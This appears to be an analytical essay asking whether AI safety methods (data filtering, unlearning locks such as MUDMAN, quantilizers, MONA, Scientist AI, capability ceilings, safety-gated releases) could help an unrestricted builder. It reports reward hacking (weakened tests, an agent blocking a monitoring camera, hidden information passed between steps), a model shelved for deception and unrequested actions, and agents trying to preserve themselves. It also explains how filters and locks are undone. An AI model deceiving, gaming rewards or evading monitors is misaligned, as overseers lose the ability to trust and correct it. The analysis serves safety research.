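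For an unrestricted builder, this failure is reassuring. The filter removed facts but not the ability to read and reason, so he could supply many of the missing facts with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to misinform the models by adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and training the filtered models on such documents often raised their scores on the hazard questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still drew the models' attention to biology, which helped them guess.

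### Can general ability rebuild a missing skill?

Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, tried something similar on a far larger model. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

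| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points gained since K3, or about 83%.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the rise in hacking ability to security content in the general data of a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Exploiting a flaw means reading unfamiliar code, guessing what it does wrong and trying things until one works, and a model practises all of this when it fixes ordinary bugs. By contrast, a model that lacks a fact about a virus has no comparable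 way to work it out.

The test also gives the model the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts. This is more like O'Brien and colleagues' questions that include the abstract than those that don't, so filtering would probably have less effect.

The drop may also have been small because K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. Moonshot therefore filtered late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the skill came from general programming ability and how much from knowledge that the filtering left in place.

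Studies that filter data from the start of training find that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject as models get larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. As the models grew from eight million to three billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins.

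These are models of specialised knowledge, and they are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from examples in its prompt. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but adds that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

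O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering toxic text from training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for behaviour that needs no precise knowledge. Hacking seems to fall between the two, since it uses both particular facts about software and general skill.

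To find out, researchers could train pairs of models at increasing levels of programming ability, with security material left out of one model's data from the start of pretraining. If the gap in hacking ability within each pair shrank as general programming improved, the models would be rebuilding the skill from general ability. If the gap grew, as it did for medicine and viruses, Moonshot's result would be due more to filtering too late. Comparing the same pairs on ordinary programming would also show whether withholding the material helps a builder. Exploit tasks can be checked automatically by running the attack, so they might be good training for programming in general, in which case a builder would want to keep them.

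### Filters that look for quality

Choosing training data is also one of the main ways to make a model more capable. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a typical quality filter. Llama 3 70B scored web pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier trained to reproduce those scores then filtered 15 trillion tokens of web text down to 1.3 trillion. On MMLU, a model trained on this selection matched one trained on a rival dataset while using almost ten times fewer tokens.

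The procedure is nearly the same as O'Brien and colleagues', but the target and the proportions differ:

| | Quality filter (*The FineWeb Datasets*) | Safety filter (O'Brien and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier looks for | Educational value | Hazardous biology |
| Who labelled its examples | A language model | Experts and a language model |
| Share of the data removed | About 91% of tokens | 5–9% of documents |
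| Amount of data | 15 trillion tokens | About 550 billion tokens |
| Computing time on H100 chips | 6,000 hours | Up to 2,880 hours |
| Effect on general ability | Large gain | No observed change |

Assuming all 80 of its chips were busy for the whole day and a half, the safety filter used up to 13 times as much compute per token as the quality filter, even though most documents never reached its classifier. A builder who wants to sort web text would have no reason to switch to the safety filter.

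In this case, safety work borrowed from capability work. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their pretraining text from the dataset of *DataComp-LM* (2024). *DataComp-LM* had already selected that text with a quality classifier trained to tell chosen reference texts from ordinary web pages. Even the "unfiltered" model therefore learned from filtered text, and the safety filter was a second pass with a narrower target.

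Quality filters have since moved further away from simply keeping or discarding documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting documents into twenty tiers and repeating the better tiers more often in training. The Beam team chose among classifiers by training series of models on the data each one selected and comparing how much computation the models needed. A classifier for this purpose has to rank documents reliably from worst to best, while a safety classifier mainly has to get one boundary right. A score for resemblance to weapons research would be poorly suited to ranking pages on history or algebra.

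The hazard classifier could help a builder find advanced biology, but it would save little work because a much simpler search would find virology papers. The Beam team trained separate classifiers to select material on programming and science. A builder who wanted a model with expertise in virology could similarly use the hazard classifier to select the documents that O'Brien and colleagues discarded and chose not to release, then repeat them in training.

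Withholding data might also slightly improve a model's other capabilities, because more of its training can go to other material. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, filtering out viral proteins improved one kind of prediction about the shape of non-viral proteins by 0.6 percentage points in the largest model. All their models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones trained on more tokens from non-viral proteins. The other two tests showed no such gain, and a builder who wants a general-purpose model would lose far more on viruses.

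### A filter for single words

Rathi and Radford's newer version of filtering, which may be more useful to a builder, filters tokens instead of whole documents. If a history of a war includes two sentences on treating wounds, a document filter must keep or discard the whole text. A token filter can skip just those sentences, either by not training the model to predict them or by also replacing them with a blank symbol. Models trained this way lost as much medical ability as models trained with document filtering, but kept more of their ability in biology. With the blank symbol, the largest model needed about 13 times as much further training as a model treated with RMU to recover its medical performance.

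Labelling the tokens is the hard part, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. They picked 600 features related to medicine, marked the tokens that activated them strongly, and trained a small classifier on these labels. Suitable training mattered more than size. One version used two small models trained on educational web text, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, with 122 million parameters in total. It scored 0.880 on a measure that penalises both missed tokens and false alarms. ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812. The final version, which used larger models trained on more medical text, scored 0.894.

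None of this is specific to medicine. Good web pages contain menus, advertisements and wrong answers in the comments, and a builder might train a similar classifier to skip them. Rathi and Radford also found that a token classifier could improve on the weak labels it learned from, while a document classifier could not. That would help wherever good labels are scarce. We don't yet know whether the extra precision is worth having when the goal is quality. Researchers could test this by filtering the same web text for quality by document and by token, then training identical models on each version with equal total computation, including what the classifiers use. If token filtering clearly produced the better model, this safety research would have given builders a better way to choose data.

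### Training a model to resist training

Filtering doesn't help a developer whose model has already learned the hazardous material. Such a developer can use unlearning, but ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse, so researchers have tried simulating the reversal during training. They make a copy of the model, let the copy relearn the hazardous material as an attacker would, and adjust the original so that this relearning works poorly. TAR is the best-known such method.

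Sondej, who works at Jagiellonian University, and three colleagues set out to improve on it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, repeat a cycle of four steps:

1. They train the original model on material it should retain and keep a running average of the gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes.
2. They train the copy, called the adversary, on the material to forget.
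3. They calculate from the adversary how each weight should change to make it worse at that material, and scale these gradients to a constant overall size.
4. They apply the changes to the original model, except where a change would damage what it should retain.

The last step uses a rule called disruption masking. If *g*ᵤ is the unlearning gradient for a weight and *g*ᵣ the retaining gradient, the change follows

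*g* = *g*ᵤ if *g*ᵤ and *g*ᵣ have the same sign, and *g* = 0 otherwise

Suppose that *g*ᵤ is 0.4 for one weight. If *g*ᵣ is 0.1, lowering the weight serves both aims, and the method lowers it. If *g*ᵣ is −0.1, lowering it would hurt the retained abilities, and the method leaves it alone. For a small step of size *α*, the loss on retained material changes by approximately

−*α* × sum of *g*ᵣ*g* over all the weights

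Every product in the sum is now zero or positive, so the loss stays the same or falls. Earlier methods relied on further training to repair the damage from unlearning.

Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, and that the masking rule accounts for most of the difference. To compare the central procedures, they removed TAR's opening step, which scrambles the model's internal activity, so full TAR might have come closer to MUDMAN's result. The largest model they tested had about one billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR because it needs a lot of computation, is hard to get right and had damaged unrelated abilities in other groups' tests.

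Locks of this kind remain weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best resistant unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training when outsiders tested them. *DETER* (2026) tries suppressing a skill during pretraining instead of afterwards. When it applied this to whole medical documents, medical ability became harder to acquire through fine-tuning.

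The masking rule is probably the most reusable part. It doesn't require *g*ᵤ to come from unlearning, so a builder could use the gradient for a new skill, such as reading medical scans, and let through only the changes that don't harm the model's mathematics. Capability research already uses a similar idea. An earlier method called A-GEM also compares gradients to stop a model forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones. The builder could also mix old material into the new training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. MUDMAN would help the builder only if its rule preserved more of the model's existing abilities than these methods do for the same amount of computation.

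### The same simulation with the opposite aim

The other main ingredient of these locks came from research on making models learn faster. Meta-learning, in the form introduced by Finn, Abbeel and Levine in 2017, looks for starting weights from which a model can pick up a new task in a few steps. It simulates those steps and judges the starting point by the result. With weights *θ*, loss *L* and a single simulated step of size *α*, it minimises the average over many tasks of

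*L*(*θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*))

where ∇*L* is the gradient. A lock can use the same expression with the sign reversed:

*L*(retain, *θ*) − *λ* *L*(forget, *θ* − *α*∇*L*(forget, *θ*))

The first term keeps the model useful, the second rewards it for still doing badly after the simulated attack, and *λ* sets the balance between them. MUDMAN simplifies this by applying the adversary's gradients directly to the original model.

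Someone who has written software to lock a model against retraining can change a sign and use it to make a model learn fast, or the reverse. But a builder who wants fast learning can start from the 2017 method, so a lock helps him only if its inventors have improved the part the two methods share.

A simple case suggests how far such improvements would carry over. Let the loss depend on one weight, with *L* = ½*k*(*θ* − *θ*\*)², where *θ*\* is the best value and *k* is the steepness. Each training step multiplies the distance from *θ*\* by (1 − *αk*), so after *n* steps the remaining share of the loss is

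(1 − *αk*)^(2*n*)

If *αk* is 0.5, four steps remove more than 99% of the loss. If a lock has flattened the slope so that *αk* is 0.01, removing 99% takes 230 steps. An attacker still succeeds eventually, or sooner with larger steps, which may be partly why real locks fail.

The builder wants *αk* close to 1 and the lock's designer wants it close to zero, so the builder can learn what to avoid from findings about what flattens the slope. Sondej and colleagues found that unlearning worked best in the first layer of each block of neurons. This is probably because only that layer can switch neurons off, and training cannot adjust the weights around a neuron that never becomes active. A builder whose model has stopped improving could look for neurons that never become active.

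Other findings may not help a builder who wants to speed up a model's learning instead of hindering it. Sondej and colleagues suspect that the simulated attack helps because it reactivates dormant knowledge, which the unlearning step can then find and erase. The builder doesn't need to do this. Their preference for training one adversary for a long time, instead of many briefly, might also be wrong for the builder, who wants a model that adapts to many different tasks.

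Researchers could settle this by adding MUDMAN's refinements to ordinary meta-learning, one at a time, and measuring how quickly the models learn unfamiliar tasks. The comparison should include a model trained normally with the same amount of computation. If none of the refinements helped, the work on locks would have added nothing new to methods for fast learning.

### Whose model is locked?

Filters and locks hinder only a builder who starts from someone else's model, and the experiments so far suggest that he can often undo a filter cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered protein model for at most $79 of computing time, using the viral sequences they had removed, though its predictions for other proteins became slightly worse. The builder's main expense would be finding the missing data, which he would need only if he wanted the model to cover the filtered subject.

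A stronger lock could be a greater disadvantage to the builder if it also slowed learning in subjects near the forbidden one. A company adapting the model to harmless vaccine research, for example, might need much more training, or might fail. Tests of a lock should therefore measure how quickly the model learns permitted subjects, as well as how much it already knows about them.

The builder could also lock his own models. A company that publishes its weights might lock them against training for some profitable task, so that rivals couldn't adapt the free model to compete with its paid one. This would weaken the rivals' copies without improving the company's own model.

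Models often lose some abilities when developers train them for others, so an unrestricted builder would gain capability if he could lock a skill in. He might simulate the later training, as locks against retraining do, and reward the model for still being good at programming at the end. Preserving a skill is a different problem from preventing a model from learning one, so a method that works for the second may not work for the first. To test this, researchers could prepare one copy of a model this way, give a second copy the same amount of ordinary programming practice, and then train both on law and medicine. If the first copy kept more of its programming ability and learned the new subjects just as well, builders would have a reason to want better locks.

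## Can designs that limit a system be turned into designs that strengthen it?

Filters and locks restrict what a model knows or can learn. Other safety designs restrict how hard a system searches for the best action, how far ahead it is trained to look, whether it acts at all, or how capable it may become. An unrestricted builder would want to remove the limit and keep the rest of the design.

Removing a limit often makes a system better, but the builder gains only if the result beats what his usual methods would have produced with the same data, computing power and tuning. Suppose a limited system scores 60 on a set of ordinary tasks, and 75 after he removes the limit. If his usual methods would have produced a system that scores 80, the design is useless to him. If they would have produced one that scores 70, the design contains an improvement, which must lie in the rest of the design because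 the limit only took options away.

### Picking from the best one per cent

Many AI systems score their possible actions and take the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was dangerous when the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. In 2016 she presented an alternative called the quantilizer.

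A quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades a careful human trader might make, each with its probability. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of them at random. If *P*(*a*) is the trusted probability of action *a*, the quantilizer chooses *a* with probability

*Q*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) / *q* if *a* is in the best fraction *q*, and *Q*(*a*) = 0 otherwise

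The quantilizer imitates the trader when *q* is 1, and makes a trade from the trader's best 1% when *q* is 0.01. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) completes the definition by dividing the remaining probability among actions that tie at the cut-off, in proportion to *P*.

The design comes with a guarantee. Let *c*(*a*) be any harm that action *a* causes, measured so that it is never negative. Because *Q*(*a*) is never larger than *P*(*a*) / *q*,

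sum of *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1 / *q*) × sum of *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the trusted trader would cause. Suppose that a market crash counts as 1 unit of harm, everything else counts as 0, and the trader would cause a crash once in a million trades. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades. It reaches that rate only if all the crash-causing trades are among the best-scoring 1%. The developer doesn't have to know which trades those are, or even that crashes are the danger.

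The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If the trader caused a crash once in 50 trades, the limit on the probability of a crash with *q* at 0.01 would be 100/50, or 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but also asks where trusted distributions come from. *when to use quantilization* says the method makes sense if a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but wouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

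Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If a system makes three choices in a row, each from the best 1%, a particular sequence of actions can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If a disaster required exactly that sequence, and the trader would cause it once in a million attempts, it could then become certain. To keep the original guarantee, the system would have to rank whole plans and choose only once.

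### Turning the dial down

An unrestricted builder can remove the limit by making *q* smaller. The average score of the chosen action then rises or stays the same, and when *q* is close enough to zero, the quantilizer always takes the highest-scoring action in the distribution. But the builder could already do that without a quantilizer, by drawing many samples from a model and keeping the best.

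Keeping the best of *n* samples carries the same guarantee. The chosen action can be disastrous only if at least one of the samples is, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance for a single sample. With 100 samples and a base rate of one in a million, the risk is again at most one in 10,000. Taylor's proof therefore bounds the risk of selection, and a builder who only wants to select can do so without the proof.

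Repeated training takes selection much further. Suppose he samples from a model, trains it on the best tenth of its answers, and does this six times. If each round made the model reproduce exactly the answers it was trained on, the final model would sample from the best millionth of the original distribution. Each round would take only ten samples per answer kept, whereas selecting directly from the original model would take about a million. The guarantee would then be worthless, because a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance under the original model could have become certain. Real training is less exact, and can also produce answers that the original model would never have written.

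A limit on selection can still help the builder when the score is unreliable. Suppose a model can write 10,000 equally likely programs for a task. A hundred of them work, and one other gets the highest score by exploiting a fault in the scoring. A system that takes the top-scoring program always fails. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 picks at random from the top 100, which are the faulty program and 99 working ones, so it succeeds 99% of the time.

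The builder could get most of this benefit without quantilizing. If he drew 460 programs at random and kept the best, he would succeed about 95% of the time. With 10,000 draws, he would succeed only 37% of the time, because he would usually find the exploit. He could also use the RLHF penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, which limits optimisation for the same reason.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that weaker optimisation would reduce performance too much to be a good safety measure, because it restricts a system's planning everywhere, including where the score is sound. The builder has the same reason to leave the limit out. Researchers could test whether quantilizers offer him anything by applying three methods to the same model with the same imperfect score: quantilizing, keeping the best of *n* samples, and training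 with the RLHF penalty. They would tune each method and count the answers that are actually right. If quantilizing never beat the other two by more than chance, it would add no capability for anyone who already had them.

### Training that looks one step ahead

Google DeepMind was more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *t* gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

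*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The number *γ* is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. This sum lets a model learn plans that pay off many steps later, including plans for cheating. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace the later rewards with somebody's opinion of the action. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Training increases

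*r*ₜ + *r*ᴬₜ

where *r*ᴬₜ is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. What actually happens later has no effect on the training of that step. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The final reward depended on whether the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the model earned approval for the quality of its tests, so it had no reason to weaken them.

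For example, suppose the model's programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and weak tests every time. Ordinary training then gives weak tests an average reward of 1 and thorough tests 0.6. An overseer who reads the tests might give the thorough ones 0.9 and the weak ones 0.2, and under MONA the model learns to write tests from these scores alone.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a two-step loan decision, where a model under ordinary training could learn to pass hidden information about applicants from one step to the next. In a third experiment, an agent moved boxes around a simulated grid monitored by a camera. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and collect reward for forbidden moves. MONA prevented this kind of cheating in all three settings. It does not prevent cheating within a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to deal with.

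### What MONA gives up

MONA does worse than ordinary reinforcement learning when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. A chess program that learns from whole games can discover that giving up its queen wins 20 moves later. If the overseer can't see that far ahead, a program trained with MONA gets low approval for the sacrifice and stops trying it. Farquhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that MONA gives a model no reason to learn strategies its overseer can't understand, but some of those strategies might be very good.

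A builder with a reliable final reward, such as the result of a chess game, would therefore put the later rewards back. He could also keep the approval and train on both. This would be a form of reward shaping, an established technique that adds rewards along the way to guide a model before it can complete the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues describe their approval as a kind of reward shaping. So removing the limit leaves the builder with a method that already existed, unless the research has found better ways to collect approval.

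A builder has more reason to keep the limit when he can't trust the final reward. In the programming experiment, he wants programs that work, and a model that writes weak tests doesn't give him those. He could have other people write the tests, but for a long piece of research there may be no reliable way to check the result. Approval also comes immediately, whereas the outcome of a long project may take weeks, so a builder in a hurry might prefer to train on the overseer's judgement of each day's work.

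So even a developer with no interest in safety would find MONA harmful for some tasks and useful for others. A fair experiment would train copies of one model on outcomes alone, with MONA, and on outcomes and approval together. It would include tasks with trustworthy outcomes and tasks with outcomes that a model can fake, and independent judges would score the work. MONA would add no capability only if neither version trained with approval did better than a model trained on outcomes with the guards against cheating that developers already use.

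### Systems that only answer

Some designs restrict a system to giving information. An oracle only answers questions. Tool AI works more like a route planner, which shows a driver the fastest roads but doesn't control the car. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses both as alternatives to systems that pursue goals in the world.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that leading companies are building agents that can plan and act across almost any task, and point to experiments in which such agents deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. They propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part forms theories to account for observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

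The probabilities are meant to reflect uncertainty about which theory is right. If *T* is a theory and *a* an action, the probability that the action causes harm is

*P*(harm | *a*) = sum over *T* of *P*(*T* | data) × *P*(harm | *a*, *T*)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% risk from an action, while a rival theory has a probability of 10% and implies a 20% risk. The combined risk is about 2.1%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.1%, and someone might take an action about 20 times as dangerous as it seemed.

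### Putting the predictor in a loop

The usual objection to all these designs is that a short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. The program lists some possible actions and uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a given goal. It carries out the action most likely to succeed, adds the result to the predictor's input, and repeats the process. The combined system pursues the goal even though the predictor still only makes predictions.

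In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues expect that people may build agents despite the risks, so they propose using Scientist AI, their safer design, as a guardrail. It would estimate the harm from an agent's next action, which would go ahead only if the estimate was low. They also hope to make non-agentic AI useful enough, especially for scientific research, that developers have less reason to build agents.

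This is a sensible answer to the worry that other people will build agents anyway. But the unrestricted builder can still replace "harm" with "success" in the formula, which turns the guardrail into a guide to which action will work. An honest estimate of uncertainty would be valuable to him, because a plan that works under several theories is a safer bet than one that works only if the most likely theory is true.

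He is less certain to end up with a better agent. If he considers ten possible actions at each step and looks five steps ahead, he has to evaluate 100,000 sequences, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning outputs its next action directly. He could use the predictor to generate a few promising plans, or train a faster model to imitate the loop's choices, but both add work that the ordinary agent doesn't need.

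Most current agents also began as predictors, because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. Builders can already turn predictors into agents this way, so Scientist AI would help them only if it were a better starting point. To test this, researchers could train a Scientist AI and an ordinary base model with the same data and computation, turn both into agents with the best available methods, and compare them on ordinary tasks. If the agent made from Scientist AI did no better, the design would add nothing for builders who could use the ordinary route. If it planned better because it modeled causes or its own uncertainty better, they would adopt the predictor and discard the rule against acting.

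### An agreed ceiling on ability

The most direct limit is a cap on overall ability. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

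Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

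Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, a week after their chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). His argument starts from compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. At a perplexity of 16, each token takes four bits on average, and at a perplexity of 8 it takes three. Pachocki regards progress at predicting text as the source of most other progress in AI.

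OpenAI published the perplexity scores of 13 models on a sample of its code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But models improved a great deal in those earlier years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and concludes that most of the progress between them came after pretraining.

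### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), and described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

One problem is that the measure, a model's loss, leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

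Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other. More subtly, a company could halve every probability its model gives and assign the rest to a meaningless token. Perplexity would exactly double, and the company could recover the original model by ignoring that token.

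He still worries that a ceiling on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Citing the same article, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a ceiling. He predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, on a general capability index from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A ceiling would therefore have roughly halved the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies, which might improve faster than his figure suggests if a ceiling led them to move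 all their effort into the later stages of training.

### When the yardstick becomes a target

A ceiling contains no design that a builder could use to strengthen a system. If he ignores it, he has the system he would have built anyway. He could reuse only the measure, perplexity, which pretraining already reduces. However, Pachocki acknowledges that the published scores show competitors where OpenAI stands, and a builder who had thought pretraining was nearly exhausted might spend more on it after seeing them.

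Companies that accept the ceiling would look for the most capable model at a permitted perplexity, and better reinforcement learning would be one way to get it. An unrestricted builder who learned of their methods could combine them with unlimited pretraining. The ceiling would then have slowed the companies that obeyed it while drawing more research into techniques that builder could use.

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would track not only loss but also a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer has little use for a score on evading monitoring. A good test of AI research would be much more valuable, because the developer could train models on similar tasks and reward the ones that did well. Keeping the tasks secret would make this harder, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever ran the test.

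## Can a technique with no technical use still speed up stronger systems?

A ceiling on ability can change who builds the strongest model and when, even though it can't make a model better. Other safety techniques may have similar indirect effects. For example, training a model to refuse questions about nerve gas doesn't improve its algebra, but a company that can show its model refuses them may be able to sell it sooner. *G*, the gain to an unrestricted builder, excludes these effects because it holds the builder's money and time fixed.

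### When safety decides the release date

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

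A company that tests for safety before each release needs a model to be both good enough to sell and safe enough to pass:

release date = the later of the two dates on which the model becomes capable enough and safe enough

Suppose a model is capable enough to release in October but would not pass its safety tests until January. A technique that saves a month of safety work would move the release up to December, while making the model more capable would not change the date. If the model had already passed its safety tests in August, the technique would not make the release any earlier.

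An unrestricted builder ignores his own safety tests, but other people may still delay his release. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. If officials treated every developer this way, the builder would want whatever evidence satisfied them, even if it didn't improve his model.

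Releasing a finished model sooner doesn't make that model stronger, though the sales can pay for the next one. The effect on capability is more direct when safety requirements apply to training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume.

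OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such frontier run. Under that rule, better monitoring could allow months of further training. The resulting model would be stronger, even though the monitoring did not directly add to its capabilities.

### Safe enough to release

Earlier release can be harmful even when the safety technique works. The people who decide on a release may accept more risk than society should, because they share in the profits but bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Suppose a company releases any model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is below 10%. It would not release a model with a 20% chance. If a new technique lowers that chance to 8%, the company releases the model, and the world faces an 8% risk it would otherwise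 have avoided.

If the company or a rival would have released the 20% model anyway, the same technique cuts the risk by more than half. The technique's value therefore depends on whether the safety test would have stopped the release. Such tests sometimes do stop releases, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose developer was well funded and had strong competitors.

Fixing minor dangers may also help fund systems with major ones. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed children. Once its makers had fixed that fault, they could sell it and spend the money on a more capable robot, which might be dangerous in a different way. This worry is strongest if AI systems can look safe at one level of ability and then, with little warning, become dangerous at the next. If danger instead grows gradually, work on today's faults is more likely to help with later ones.

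### What a reputation for safety is worth

Some business customers trust Anthropic's models more than its competitors', and Anthropic can spend its revenue on computing power. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

These growth rates allow a rough conversion of sales into time. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a company whose reputation for safety raises its sales by a fraction *s* reaches any given level of revenue earlier by

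log₁₀(1 + *s*) years

An extra 10% in sales puts Anthropic's revenue about 15 days ahead, and a doubling puts it 3.6 months ahead. OpenAI is growing more slowly, so an extra 10% puts its revenue about four weeks ahead. Stronger models would arrive early by less than this, because training needs more than money. Some of the extra sales would also come from rivals. A bank that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't increase the total going to developers of powerful AI.

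### Do careful developers fall behind?

A safety technique that costs something to use might also help the developers who refuse to use it. One forum author argues that safety research without regulation puts more reckless developers in the lead, and bases the argument on four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Developers with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
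3. Reckless developers are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful developers will adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless ones.

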